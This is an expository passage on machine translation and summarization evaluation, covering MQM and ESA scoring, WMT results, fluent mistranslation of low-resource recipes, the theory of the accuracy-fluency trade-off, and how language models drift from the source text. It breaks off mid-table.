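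A single score is easy to collect, and it works well enough for choosing between two systems when one is better in every respect. It is much less useful when one system is more accurate and the other more fluent, because the result depends on how much weight each annotator gives each quality.

### Counting errors by category

Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) separates fluency from accuracy by classifying individual errors. A professional translator highlights each error, assigns it a category such as mistranslation or grammar, and labels it major or minor. A formula then calculates the overall score from these errors.

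Lim and colleagues use the formula to compute separate scores for accuracy and fluency. A major error costs 5 points, a minor error costs 1, and a punctuation error costs 0.1. Errors of accuracy and terminology count towards the accuracy penalty, while errors of fluency, style and local convention (such as the format of a date) count towards the fluency penalty. If $e_c$ is the total penalty in category $c$, the score is

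$$s_c = \max(0,\ 25 - e_c).$$

A translation with no errors scores 25 for fluency and 25 for accuracy. Five major accuracy errors reduce the accuracy score to 0. If the output is so bad that the annotator labels it a "non-translation", it gets 0 for both.

An annotator applying this to the two sentences about Iraq would mark two minor word-order errors and no accuracy errors in the clumsy version. In the smooth version, the annotator would mark a major mistranslation for turning the question into a claim, a minor grammatical error for switching from "its" to "they", and a punctuation error for the question mark after a statement.

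| Translation | Accuracy | Fluency | Total penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Can the US their occupation sustained ..." | 25 | 25 − 2 = 23 | 2 |
| "The US can maintain its occupation ..." | 25 − 5 = 20 | 25 − 1 − 0.1 = 23.9 | 6.1 |

The clumsy translation scores much better overall. But an annotator who found it hard to follow might call both word-order errors major. Its fluency score would then fall to 15 and its total penalty would rise to 10, which would rank it below the misleading translation. The accuracy scores would still be 25 for the clumsy translation and 20 for the misleading one, so a reader who checked accuracy separately would still know which to trust.

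The example also shows how much the score depends on the weights. Six minor grammar slips carry a larger total penalty than one major mistranslation, and the penalty for a major mistranslation is 5 points whether it changes the colour of a car or the dose of a medicine. Separate subtotals keep the grammar slips from obscuring the mistranslation, but they don't measure how much harm the mistranslation could do.

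MQM scores also do little to distinguish good translations from one another. In the WMT data that Lim and colleagues analysed, about 56% of translations had full marks for fluency and 58% for accuracy. Across all the translations, the correlation between the two scores was 0.39, far below the correlations from 2007. Annotators may find it easier to separate fluency from accuracy when they have to name each error. But the figures aren't directly comparable, because the 2007 correlations compared whole systems, and averaging over many sentences tends to strengthen a correlation.

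### What WMT used in 2025 and 2026

MQM is slow and expensive, and in 2025 WMT used it for only two of the 16 language pairs that people evaluated, English to Korean and Japanese to Chinese. For the other 14, annotators used Error Span Annotation, or ESA, according to *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025). They highlighted errors and labelled them major or minor, but did not assign categories. They then scored the whole segment, usually a paragraph, from 0 to 100.

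Severity is a poor substitute for the missing categories. Under the ESA guidelines, an error is major if it significantly changes the meaning or makes the text hard to understand. A fluent sentence that reverses the source's meaning can therefore get the same label as a sentence too tangled to follow easily.

The WMT (2026) task description specifies contrastive ESA, in which annotators see several translations of the same document side by side. They still mark errors without categories and give each translation a single score. In *Contrastive ESA*, Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) tested the method on English-to-Japanese translations by nine systems and a professional translator. Showing three translations at once, instead of one, cut the average time per segment from 78 to 54 seconds. It also reduced the average difference between two annotators' scores for the same translation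 from 20 points to 17.

The guidelines for contrastive ESA define each range of scores by both meaning and naturalness. A score from 85 to 100 requires complete transfer of meaning and perfectly natural wording, while 45 to 60 is for a translation with noticeable inaccuracies and awkward phrasing. A beautifully written paragraph that reverses an important point in the source fits neither description, so the annotator has to compromise between a high score for style and a lower one for meaning.

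When three translations were shown on screen together, the professional translator's averaged 81.3, slightly below Gemini 2.5 Pro's at 83.2. The professional might have made more mistakes or written less natural Japanese, but a reader can't tell which from the single score.

WMT does have one measure in 2026 that prevents good style from making up for a mistranslation. In a related task, programs must predict which translated segments are free of errors. WMT counts a segment as error-free only if annotators scored it at least 85 and marked no errors in it, either in fluency or in consistency with the source. This standard is useful for deciding whether to publish a translation without further checks, but a segment that fails could have either kind of problem.

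### Fluent falsehood in endangered languages

Some of the clearest examples of fluent mistranslation come from languages with little written material. For *ELR-1000*, Joshi, Gogoi and colleagues (2025) collected 1,060 traditional recipes in ten languages of eastern India from 394 people, nearly all of them rural women. Native speakers translated three recipes per language into English, and so did six language models (Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and three open models). Each model translated the recipes once from a plain request and once from a long prompt that gave background on the language, sample translations and advice on preserving cultural terms.

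Two LLM judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, compared the models' translations with the human ones and scored each translation from 1 to 5 for adequacy, fluency, comprehensibility and cultural appropriateness. People checked a sample of the scores. For nearly all models and languages, scores for fluency and comprehensibility were higher than those for adequacy and cultural appropriateness. Joshi and colleagues call this pattern "fluent falsehood". They don't report separate averages for fluency and adequacy, so the size of the gap is unclear.

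One cook announced a curry of star fruit and fish, which Gemini 2.5 Flash translated as a dish of bamboo shoot and fish. Gemini also omitted the cook's mortar and pestle from the list of utensils and added a cutting board and a gas stove. In Bodo recipes, models replaced silkworms with mushrooms or ordinary meat. For the hardest languages, they often made up an entirely different recipe.

Another recipe was for drumstick, a long green pod that the cook picked from a tree and fried with tomatoes. A model turned this into a vegetable curry called "Sujani", with headings, numbered steps and a note saying that the name seemed to be a local term for certain greens. The ingredient list included soap nuts and the line "Wait for the elderly to wake up". Most of the lines were good English, and the layout made it look like a real recipe.

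The longer prompt helped every model. Mistral Small 3.1's output improved from nonsense, scoring 1.0, to usable translations, scoring 4.0 or more. Gemini translated the star fruit and the mortar and pestle correctly, but it still added a chopping board, which cooks in these communities almost never use. Some of the errors therefore came from missing information that a user could supply, though few users would have a detailed briefing on the language.

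The study covers only 30 translated recipes, and both judges came from companies whose models were tested. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better. The judges scored all four qualities in one pass, so fluency could have influenced their adequacy scores. That bias would have made the gap look smaller, so it can't explain the result.

A likely reason for the gap is that the model has learned from a vast amount of English but may have seen hardly any Bodo. It has seen so many English recipes that it can write a convincing one whatever the source contains. When it doesn't recognize a word in the source, it can substitute an ingredient that often appears in English recipes. By contrast, it understands a language like French well enough that its fluent translations are usually also accurate.

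The differences among the ten languages fit this explanation. Translations were noticeably better from Khortha and Sadri, which are related to Hindi, than from Bodo, Kaman Mishmi, Ho, Santhali and Mundari, which belong to other language families. Similarity to Hindi can also cause errors. Several models translated an ingredient called "jhingi" as prawns, perhaps because the Hindi word for prawn is "jhinga". Rare ingredients and inconsistent spelling must have caused some errors too, but all ten sets of texts were recipes, so the subject alone can't explain why translations from some languages were so much worse.

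The direction of translation also matters. When a model writes in a language that was rare in its training data, its fluency may suffer before its accuracy does, as happened in Kochelka and colleagues' Upper Sorbian texts. But those models worked from structured data that was easy for them to interpret. A model translating from one poorly documented language into another could lose both fluency and accuracy.

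Kocmi and colleagues report that in WMT's 2025 evaluation, the best system for translating English into Maasai, an East African language, averaged 11.5 out of 100. In each of the other 13 language pairs evaluated with ESA, the best system scored at least 82. The Maasai annotators agreed poorly with one another, so the exact figure is doubtful, but the translations were clearly very bad. Because each translation received only one overall score, the average doesn't show whether the systems wrote broken Maasai or readable Maasai with the wrong meaning.

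## Why the two qualities can trade off

An editor who knew Bodo could correct a mistranslated recipe without making its English worse. Other translation problems have no such fix, because the most accurate wording is awkward and the most natural wording leaves something out. Two mathematical arguments suggest that translators cannot always avoid choosing between accurate and natural wording. One is about different translations of the same sentence, and the other is about a translation system's output as a whole.

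### Accuracy and fluency as probabilities

For a source $x$ and a translation $y$, Lim and colleagues measure fluency as $p(y)$, the probability of the translation as a text in its own language. They measure accuracy as $p(x \mid y)$, the probability of recovering $x$ by translating $y$ back. A translation that drops a detail makes the source harder to recover, so it scores lower on accuracy.

Bayes' rule connects these two measures to $p(y \mid x)$, the probability of the translation given the source. In logarithms, it reads

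$$\log p(x \mid y) + \log p(y) = \log p(y \mid x) + \log p(x).$$

The last term depends only on the source, so it is the same for every translation. Lim and colleagues assume that a translator has narrowed the choice to a few good translations, all with close to the highest possible $p(y \mid x)$. The right-hand side is then roughly constant across them, so if one is more accurate than another, it must be less fluent by about the same amount.

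They illustrate this with German translations of "I issued you a refund of the book" that translation systems submitted to WMT. Three of the translations differ only in the verb. One reads "Ich gab Ihnen eine Rückerstattung des Buches", and the other two replace "gab" with "habe ... ausgestellt" or "stellte ... aus". In the table, the human scores are out of 25 and come from MQM error marks. The probabilities come from the translation model NLLB-200, and a logarithm closer to zero means a higher probability.

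| Verb | Human accuracy | Human fluency | $\log p(x \mid y)$ | $\log p(y)$ | Sum | $\log p(y \mid x)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gab | 23.0 | 25.0 | −10.81 | −56.0 | −66.81 | −10.31 |
| habe ... ausgestellt | 24.3 | 24.7 | −6.13 | −64.0 | −70.13 | −12.13 |
| stellte ... aus | 25.0 | 23.0 | −6.44 | −70.0 | −76.44 | −14.75 |

"Gab" means "gave", which is less exact than "issued". "Stellte ... aus" is exact, but German speakers typically use that tense of the verb only in formal writing. The version with "habe ... ausgestellt" falls in between. The human scores for accuracy rise from top to bottom and those for fluency fall, as the argument predicts.

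The probabilities fit the argument less well. The sums should be nearly equal, but they differ by almost 10. If the logarithms are natural, the product $p(x \mid y)\,p(y)$ is about 15,000 times larger for the "gab" version than for the "stellte ... aus" version. Subtracting $\log p(y \mid x)$ from each sum should also give the same $\log p(x)$, because the source is the same. Instead it gives −56.5, −58.0 and −61.7, so the model's estimates are inconsistent with Bayes' rule. This may be because Lim and colleagues estimated $p(y)$ by running the translation model with an empty source, which is an unusual way to use it.

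The trade-off between accuracy and fluency is also smaller than the three versions suggest. Lim and colleagues list five more translations of the sentence. "Ich habe Ihnen das Buch zurückerstattet" ("I have refunded you the book") scored 24.2 for accuracy and 25 for fluency, making it more accurate than the "gab" version and just as fluent. Another, with the verb "erteilt", scored 25 for accuracy and 24 for fluency, making it as accurate as the "stellte ... aus" version and more fluent. A translator who knew all eight versions would therefore reject both the "gab" and "stellte ... aus" versions. The two better versions differ by only about one point on each scale, which is the deduction for a single minor error.

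### How selection creates a negative correlation

This argument depends mainly on the assumption that all the candidates have nearly equal $p(y \mid x)$. If someone rolls two dice many times and keeps only the rolls that add up to 7, a high number on one die always goes with a low number on the other, although neither die affects the other. Similarly, if we keep only translations with nearly the same sum of log accuracy and log fluency, higher accuracy will go with lower fluency, whatever the translations are like.

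The trade-off is still real for a translator, who chooses only among good versions. But the argument is not evidence that polishing a translation causes mistakes.

A simulation by Lim and colleagues suggests that selection isn't the only possible cause of the trade-off. They replaced texts with numbers drawn from a joint normal distribution, in which the "source" and its "translation" tend to be high or low together. For each source, they generated 10,000 candidate translations and kept the 10% with the highest $p(y \mid x)$. With one number per text, the most typical source showed no trade-off, and the trade-off grew stronger as sources became more unusual. With two, four or eight numbers per text, most sources showed a trade-off even among all 10,000 candidates.

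The simulation suggests that the two qualities trade off when the source is unusual. The best match for such a source is an unusual translation, so more common wording takes the translation further from the message. For a typical source, the best match is a typical translation, which is both accurate and fluent. Real translators may recognise this problem, though a few correlated numbers are a very simple model of language.

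Lim and colleagues then applied the two probability measures to real translations. They used 399 segments from studies of how people translate, 1,079 from people learning to translate, and 11,219 from systems that took part in WMT between 2020 and 2023. Each segment had about ten different translations on average. In each collection, accuracy and fluency were negatively correlated across the translations of most segments.

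Length may explain some of this trade-off. Every additional word lowers $p(y)$, even in idiomatic text, so a translation can look more fluent by leaving something out. One WMT passage describes a charity's work in Ghana in two sentences, and one system omitted the second. Its translation scored as much more fluent than a complete one, with a $\log p(y)$ of −498 compared with −816, but less accurate, with a $\log p(x \mid y)$ of −120.5 compared with −45.75.

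Human scores for the same two translations differed in the same directions, with 19 versus 25 for accuracy and 25 versus 24 for fluency. A shorter text also gives the writer fewer chances to make a grammatical mistake. Omitting a difficult sentence trades accuracy for fluency, but in a different way from choosing between "gave" and "issued".

### Simpson's paradox

When Lim and colleagues pooled all the segments in each collection, the negative correlations between the two probability measures became positive, at 0.63 for the translation studies, 0.69 for the learners and 0.68 for the WMT systems. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship within separate groups disappears or reverses in the combined data.

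A made-up example with two sentences and three translations of each shows how this happens. Each cell gives accuracy first and then fluency.

| | Version A | Version B | Version C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy sentence | 25, 23 | 24, 24 | 23, 25 |
| Hard sentence | 15, 13 | 14, 14 | 13, 15 |

Within each row, accuracy and fluency have a correlation of −1, because each point gained in one is a point lost in the other. Across all six translations, however, the correlation is about 0.95, because the hard sentence lowers both scores by ten points. A translator working on the hard sentence still has to choose among scores of 15 and 13, 14 and 14, and 13 and 15. The pooled correlation doesn't help with that choice because it mostly reflects how sentences differ in difficulty.

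Human ratings of the WMT translations were also negatively correlated within most segments, although the pooled correlation was 0.39. This could explain how a trade-off can exist despite the very high correlations between whole systems in 2007. Ratings of the learners' sentences were mostly negatively correlated within segments too, but the pooled correlation was close to zero (−0.09), so pooling hid the trade-off without reversing it. Lim and colleagues suggest that this may be because so many of the learners' sentences had full marks (64% for fluency and 71% for accuracy).

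The human ratings are important evidence because they don't depend on NLLB-200 or Bayes' rule. To check that the negative correlations weren't due to chance, Lim and colleagues randomly re-paired the accuracy and fluency scores within each segment. The real correlations differed significantly from the shuffled ones in both collections.

But shuffling can't rule out the effect of selection. Systems that enter WMT are mostly competent, so their translations of an ordinary sentence may be about equally good overall. In the refund example, the sum of the two human scores ranges only from 48.0 to 49.2 across the eight versions. As with the dice, when the total hardly varies, a higher score for one quality has to go with a lower score for the other.

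The human ratings also give little support to the probability argument as an explanation. If both methods measured the same trade-off, segments with the strongest trade-off in the probabilities should also have had the strongest in the human ratings, but the correlation between the two was 0.003 for the learners and 0.022 for WMT. The simulation predicted stronger trade-offs for unusual sources. The probabilities showed a weak trend in that direction, while the human ratings showed a slight trend in the opposite direction. People do rate the more accurate versions of a sentence as less fluent more often than expected by chance, but the argument from Bayes' rule doesn't correctly predict which sentences this happens with.

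### The same problem in photographs

The argument about whole systems began in image processing. A program that restores a blurry photograph can try to match the original as closely as possible or to produce something that looks like a real photograph. Blau and Michaeli (2017) proved in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff* that these aims conflict.

They define realism by how well the best possible critic could tell restored pictures from real ones. Let $d$ be the total variation distance between the distributions of real and restored pictures, which is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. If a picture is equally likely to be real or restored, the critic is right with probability $(1 + d)/2$, which is one half when the distributions match.

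Blau and Michaeli use a small example to show how accuracy can reduce realism. The original value is always −1, 0 or 1, but noise has distorted the reading. To keep the average squared error low, a program should output in-between values such as 0.4, which no original has. In a photograph, this averaging produces blur, because an average of several sharp pictures is not sharp. A program could avoid in-between values by always choosing the most probable original. But if 0 is sufficiently less common than the other two values, the program will never choose it, and its outputs as a whole will differ from the originals because they contain no zeros.

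The proof holds for any measure of error. The less error a program is allowed, the less realistic its pictures can be, though in some cases the limit on realism stays the same. For squared error, Blau and Michaeli also found that perfect realism never requires more than twice the smallest possible error. They then compared 16 programs for enlarging photographs. None had both the lowest error and the greatest realism, and among the programs closest to that ideal, the more realistic ones were less accurate. Researchers still use the result in image restoration. For example, *Flow Map Denoisers* (2026) combines it with a later exact formula for squared error.

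### A limit on every translation system

Flamich and colleagues extended the proof to translation, where the output is in a different language from the input and there is no original to restore. A system's accuracy is the average closeness in meaning between its translations and the source, a reference translation or both. Its naturalness is the closeness of its whole output to ordinary writing in the target language. For each level of naturalness $N$, they ask how accurate the best possible system could be:

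$$A(N) = \max_{Q_{y|x}} \; -\mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(x, y^r, y^c)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad -D(Q_y, R_y) \ge N.$$

Here $Q_{y|x}$ is a translation system, $y^c$ is its translation and $y^r$ is the reference. $\Delta$ measures inaccuracy, and $D$ measures the distance between the distribution of the system's output, $Q_y$, and that of ordinary writing, $R_y$. The minus signs make higher values better, and $N = 0$ means perfect naturalness.

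The first part of their theorem is that $A(N)$ never rises as $N$ rises. A stricter requirement for naturalness can only rule out systems, and the most accurate system left can't be more accurate than the most accurate one in the full set.

The second part is that the curve is concave (it bends downwards) if $D$ is convex in its first argument. Convexity means that a mixture of two distributions is never further from $R_y$ than the average of their separate distances. We can combine the most accurate systems at two levels of naturalness by tossing a coin to decide which one translates each text. The combined system's accuracy is exactly the average of the two, and its naturalness is at least the average. The best system at the halfway level must be at least as accurate as this combination, so the curve can't dip below the straight line between the two points.

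On a concave curve, the trade-off gets worse towards the extremes. If a system's output is already very natural, making it slightly more natural greatly reduces its accuracy, and vice versa.

In the German sentence "Meine Lehrerin ist nett", the ending "-in" shows that the teacher is female. A single translation as "My female teacher is nice" wouldn't reveal that a machine had produced it. But a system that spelled out the ending every time would write phrases like "female teacher", "female doctor" and "female neighbour" far more often than they appear in ordinary English. A system that always wrote "my teacher" would be closer to English usage but would lose the teacher's gender. Choosing between the two by coin toss would give intermediate fluency and faithfulness.

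A longer text may make the choice easier. If the next sentence mentions the teacher again, "she" conveys her sex without sounding odd. Japanese honorifics, Flamich and colleagues' other example, are harder to handle this way because English would need repeated explanations of the speakers' relationship. Flamich and colleagues expect the trade-off to be mild when translating between close languages, such as Spanish and Catalan, and more severe between distant ones, such as German and Japanese.

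### What counts as natural

The theorem alone doesn't prove that a trade-off always exists. A flat line never rises and is also concave, so $A(N)$ could have the same value at every level of naturalness. A trade-off exists only if the most accurate system is less than perfectly natural, which depends on the choice of $R_y$, the standard for ordinary writing.

Defining $R_y$ as whatever the most accurate system writes would remove the trade-off, because that system would then be perfectly natural by definition. Flamich and colleagues reject this choice because it would make the standard for natural English depend on the source language, so translations from German and Japanese would have different standards. They argue that $R_y$ should describe text that people originally wrote in the target language. The most accurate system's output would then match $R_y$ exactly only by a remarkable coincidence.

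Flamich and colleagues also consider using human translations as the standard. An accuracy measure might happen to favour a system that reproduces the exact mix of wordings human translators use. But they prove that when some sources have more than one possible translation, an arbitrarily small change in the texts and their translations can destroy this match, so no accuracy measure can guarantee naturalness in general.

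These results are about systems, and Flamich and colleagues point out that many individual translations are both fully accurate and fluent. A translator can't use the theorem to determine whether a particular sentence involves a trade-off. The theorem is also no reason to accept an invented ingredient in a recipe, since the correct ingredient would usually sound just as natural.

Naturalness by this definition differs from fluency in the ordinary sense. A system that always translated a word as "start" and never as "begin" would be slightly unnatural, because English writers use both, but its sentences would be no harder to read.

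### Choosing among 1,024 translations

Nobody can calculate $A(N)$ for real translation, because that would require searching every possible system. Flamich and colleagues estimated it by having Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash produce 1,024 German translations of each English text in WMT's 2024 test set.

They measured accuracy with chrF, which counts short strings of characters that a translation shares with the reference, and Comet, a neural network that predicts human ratings. For naturalness, they used a small language model, Gemma 2, to calculate how improbable each translation was per token, then compared the average with that of 20,000 entries from German news. They treated more probable text as more natural because all the systems they examined wrote less probable text than the news.

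They then chose one translation of each text by maximising

$$\text{accuracy} + \beta \times \text{average log-probability per token},$$

and repeated this for weights $\beta$ from 0.0001 to 10,000. A small weight selects the most accurate candidates and a large one selects the most probable. As the weight increased, average accuracy fell along a concave curve. For the sentence "I've wanted to fly since I was a child", for example, the candidates included a fully accurate translation and another that was less accurate but more fluent by this measure.

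Flamich and colleagues treat the curve's shape as confirmation of their theorem, but the selection method guarantees that shape. Putting more weight on one score can never lower that score or raise the other, and the points selected by such weighted sums always lie on a concave curve. The experiment still provides some evidence of a trade-off, because the curve would have been a single point if one candidate for each text had been best on both measures. It also shows roughly how much one score falls as the other rises.

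The researchers acknowledge that the estimate is also too optimistic. They used the scores to choose the best candidate separately for each text, which no real system could do. Average probability is also only a rough measure of naturalness. A system's output could match German news in average probability but differ from it in many other ways, and text that is much more predictable than news would also be unnatural.

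### Opposing scores among the best systems

Flamich and colleagues also plotted the systems from WMT's 2024 evaluation. All the English-to-German systems fell below the estimated curve, and those with the best human ratings were closest to it.

A second set of plots used human MQM scores for English to German, English to Spanish and Japanese to Chinese translation. Among the weaker systems, the more accurate ones were also more fluent, but near the frontier (the edge of the plot formed by the best systems), greater accuracy went with lower fluency. The pattern was clearest for English to German and Japanese to Chinese.

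The trade-off could explain a surprising result from that year. A system from the company Unbabel came first on the automatic measures, but human judges preferred others. The judges rated it highly for accuracy but less well for fluency. Flamich and colleagues say its developers had optimised it for Comet, an automatic measure. They attribute the result to the trade-off and use it to argue against rating systems with a single score.

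The pattern at the frontier is weaker evidence of a trade-off than it looks, because it follows from how the frontier is defined. A system is on the frontier only if no other system is at least as good on both qualities and better on one. So if two frontier systems have different scores, one must be more accurate and the other more fluent. Random rating errors could produce this pattern among a few closely matched systems.

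The frontier of existing systems may fall short of the theoretical limit. Unbabel's system might have had room to become more fluent without losing accuracy, and systems built since 2024 may be both more fluent and more accurate. The theorem still applies to newer systems, but a plot of past entrants can't show how close any of them came to the limit.

Choosing between two translation systems sometimes means choosing between accuracy and fluency. *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?* (Shayegh, Peter and colleagues, 2025) compared the human scores of 463 pairs of systems from WMT's 2023 and 2024 evaluations. In 330 pairs, or 71%, the same system was better on both accuracy and fluency. In the other 133, one was more accurate and the other more fluent. The share of opposing pairs varied only from 26% to 33% across the five sets of translations.

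So a user choosing between two of those systems would usually have found that one was better on both qualities. The exceptions are common enough to matter, although some probably involve differences too small to be reliable. When Shayegh and colleagues built artificial systems from the same translations to exaggerate the differences in each quality, the share of opposing pairs rose to between 49% and 71%. The result therefore depends strongly on which systems are compared.

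The measured trade-off also depends on how researchers classify errors. Lim and colleagues count terminology errors against accuracy. Flamich and colleagues count a term that is inappropriate for its context against fluency in the English-to-German and Japanese-to-Chinese data. The same wrong word could therefore lower a translation's accuracy score in one study and its fluency score in the other.

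Shayegh and Kazemi (2026), in *Mind Which Bird You Favour*, warn that this sorting is subjective and that changing it changes the scores. They add that the systems WMT evaluates with MQM are a small, filtered sample whose characteristics vary widely from year to year and between languages. They found that the 2024 Japanese-to-Chinese data, one of the two sets where Flamich and colleagues saw the clearest opposition, had a shortage of systems that erred in only one of the two ways.

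### Accuracy and natural syntax in novels

Literary translation should be a good place to find a trade-off, since translators of novels care about style and often face idioms and metaphors that have no direct equivalent. Griebel and Underwood looked for one in 130,486 paragraphs from 106 novels in 16 languages. The English versions came from human translators, Google Translate and TranslateGemma, a small language model specialised for translation.

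They measured fluency with the classifier that compares a paragraph's syntax with that of novels originally written in English, and faithfulness with COMET-KIWI, a neural network that compares a translation directly with its source. The two scores were almost unrelated at first, with a rank correlation of −0.037.

Paragraph length was hiding part of the relationship. Longer paragraphs tended to score lower on both faithfulness (a correlation of −0.264) and fluency (−0.157), which pushed the two scores in the same direction. This is similar to the effect of hard sentences in Simpson's paradox. Griebel and Underwood corrected for it with a partial correlation, which estimates the relationship between the scores for paragraphs of equal length:

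$$\frac{-0.0374 - (-0.2641)(-0.1565)}{\sqrt{(1 - 0.2641^2)(1 - 0.1565^2)}} \approx -0.083.$$

The corrected correlation was negative in every range of paragraph lengths. It was strongest, at −0.125, for paragraphs of 61 to 100 words. Griebel and Underwood had expected a trade-off mainly in the language model's translations, with a weaker or different relationship in the human ones. They found the opposite:

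| Translator | Correlation after correcting for length |
|---|---|
| Human translators | −0.078 |
| Google Translate | −0.051 |
| TranslateGemma | +0.013 |

All of these correlations are tiny. A correlation of −0.083 means that one score accounts for less than 1% of the variation in the other. With so many paragraphs, even a very weak relationship is statistically significant. The size also depends on the classifier, since three alternative versions gave overall correlations between −0.034 and −0.072. These results are compatible with a slight trade-off, but they leave unexplained most of what makes a paragraph fluent or faithful.

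Even the slight trade-off may come partly from how fluency was measured. Griebel and Underwood trained the fluency classifier on English novels published between 1800 and 1930. A modern system that writes clear contemporary English could score poorly because it doesn't sound like a nineteenth-century novelist. Human translators may have an advantage, since some worked in that period or imitated its style. About 28% of the human paragraphs scored above 0.5 for fluency, compared with 21% for Google Translate and 15% for TranslateGemma.

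COMET-KIWI seems to measure mainly accuracy. Shayegh and colleagues tested the same version on the WMT data, and when one system was more accurate and the other more fluent, it scored the more accurate one higher 72% of the time. But Griebel and Underwood suspect that it also gives higher scores to translations that stay close to the wording or structure of the source. If so, a translation that rearranged a German sentence into natural English would score lower even if it kept the meaning. That bias alone could produce a small negative correlation.

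Mismatched paragraphs could have the same effect, particularly for the human translations. The collection pairs each source paragraph with a passage from a published translation, and sometimes the two don't match. A mismatched paragraph from a published novel can be excellent English but unrelated to its supposed source, so it would look like a fluent but unfaithful translation. Griebel and Underwood inspected 30 of the most doubtful pairs and found that over 93% were mismatched. They removed the worst cases, about 2% of the translations, but some less obvious ones may remain.

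The study also compares different paragraphs, so it groups simple dialogue with dense description. A negative correlation between fluency and accuracy across these paragraphs doesn't show that any translator had to give up accuracy to make a particular paragraph more fluent. Researchers could test this more directly by comparing translations of the same paragraph, since the collection has machine translations and at least two human translations of each one.

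## How text generation drifts away from the source

Errors such as wrongly stating that a woman died on her birthday seem to be a side effect of how a language model chooses each token. The text so far makes some continuations likely, and this can outweigh the source. A conflict between accurate and natural wording can't explain the birthday error, because the correct sentence would have read just as well.

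### Habit and the source

Bayes' rule splits the probability of the next token $y_t$ into two factors. With $x$ for the source, $y_{<t}$ for the text so far and $y_{\le t}$ for the text including the new token, it reads

$$p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) = p(y_t \mid y_{<t}) \times \frac{p(x \mid y_{\le t})}{p(x \mid y_{<t})}.$$

The first factor, which we can call habit, is the token's probability without the source. It reflects what usually comes next in text of this kind. Habit supplies much of the grammar, but also the most common names, dates and phrases. The second factor, the source ratio, is how much more probable the source becomes when the text includes the new token.

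Suppose an article reports that Joan Smith has won an election, and the summary so far reads "The winner was". Without the article, the model would make "John" 30 times as probable as "Joan". The article shifts the odds tenfold towards "Joan", which still leaves "John" three times as probable. A system that always takes the more probable token will write "John", and one that samples between the two at these odds will do so three times out of four. "The winner was John Smith" is good English, but it is wrong. Because the wrong name is now part of the text so far, "he" also becomes more likely than "she" in the next sentence.

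A careful reader of the article would favour "Joan" by far more than 10 to 1, but the source ratio depends on how well the model has learned to use sources. In *Two Views, Two Strengths*, Lee, Park and Lim (2026) measured something close to this ratio by giving six models a question with a passage, then replacing the passage with one from another question. The log-probability of the tokens in the models' original answers fell by several nats, and each nat lost divides the probability by about 2.7. The passage therefore usually had a strong influence, though the model's habits can sometimes outweigh it.

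The equation holds for any probabilities, so it isn't evidence about how a network works inside. Researchers can use it by running a model without the source to estimate habit, changing the weight given to habit, and checking whether the errors change as the equation predicts.

### Learning to guess from unsupported references

Training makes each reference text more probable given its source. When the reference contains a detail that the source lacks, as references in XSum often do, the model can predict that detail only from patterns learned in training or from loose hints in the source. It therefore learns to guess details that the source doesn't provide.

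King, Shen and colleagues give an example from football news in *Don't Say What You Don't Know* (2022). The reference summary said that Cheltenham Town had signed "Hibernian striker Brian Graham on a free transfer", but the article did not mention his first name, his position or that the transfer was free. BART wrote that the club had signed "Hibernian midfielder Scott Graham on loan until the end of the season".

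In a sample of 43 summaries about signings, all gave the player's full name and 88% gave his position. Suppose the model gives a probability of 12% to leaving out the position and 35% to "midfielder", and divides the rest among other positions. "Midfielder" is then the most probable choice, even though it is more likely to be wrong than right. King and colleagues found that BART's summaries favoured common positions even more heavily than its training summaries did, as this explanation predicts.

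*Tackling Hallucinations in Neural Chart Summarization* (2023) reports a more direct test. The researchers took a set of chart descriptions that contained no unsupported statements and made a second version by inserting sentences from the language model GPT-2 at random places. They then trained a separate T5 model on each version. In 50 outputs from each model, they found no invented details from the one trained on the clean descriptions and 27 from the one trained on the altered descriptions.

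Unsupported training text can therefore cause extrinsic errors. The experiment doesn't show how many XSum errors have this cause, since random GPT-2 sentences are much cruder than a journalist's background knowledge. The altered training also made 43 of the 50 outputs repetitive, so it reduced fluency as well as faithfulness.

Removing every flawed reference may not be necessary. *Controlled Hallucinations* (2020) keeps the noisy training data but adds a "hallucination knob", a setting that controls how much unsupported information appears in the output.

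### Fluent translations of unfamiliar text

If a model can extract little information from its source, the source ratio is close to 1 for every token and the model writes almost entirely from habit. Early neural translation systems showed this. Koehn and Knowles (2017), in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, trained separate German-to-English systems on legal, medical and computing texts, the Koran, and film subtitles, then tested each on the other kinds of text. They did the same with statistical systems, an older type that assembles translations from short phrases.

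One subtitle, "Schaue um dich herum", means "Look around you". The neural system trained on the Koran translated it as "Take heed of your own souls", and the one trained on computing texts translated it as "Switches to paused". Both outputs are typical of the text each system was trained on. The statistical system trained on medical texts produced "Schaue by dich around", which is useless, but the reader can see that something has gone wrong.

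Neural translation systems also made fluent errors with single words. One that had never seen the verb in a German sentence about police closing in on a man wrote that they "stabbed him", while a statistical system left the verb in German. Neural output wasn't always fluent, though. A neural system trained on legal texts translated a subtitle as "Sughum gravecorn".

Koehn and Knowles compared the systems mainly by BLEU, a measure of word overlap with a reference translation, which can't separate fluency from accuracy. Müller, Rios and Sennrich examined the two separately in *Domain Robustness in Neural Machine Translation* (2019). They found that on unfamiliar kinds of text, neural systems were mostly fluent but inaccurate, while statistical systems were mostly accurate but not fluent. These systems are obsolete, but the invented Bodo recipes suggest that large language models can fail in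 the same way as the neural systems when they barely know the source language.

### Giving the source more weight

If habit is outweighing the source, reducing its weight should correct some errors. A method called context-aware decoding does this without retraining the model. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, run the model with and without the source at each step and give every possible next token the score

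$$s(y_t) = (1+a)\log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - a\log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}).$$

The system turns these scores back into probabilities and chooses a token as usual. Any question or instruction from the user stays in both versions of the prompt. Substituting the two factors from Bayes' rule gives

$$e^{s(y_t)} \propto p(y_t \mid y_{<t}) \times \left(\frac{p(x \mid y_{\le t})}{p(x \mid y_{<t})}\right)^{1+a}.$$

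The method therefore leaves habit as it was and raises the source ratio to a higher power. In the election example, the odds change as follows:

| Setting | Habit, for "John" | Source, for "Joan" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a = 0$ (ordinary decoding) | 30 | 10 | "John", 3 to 1 |
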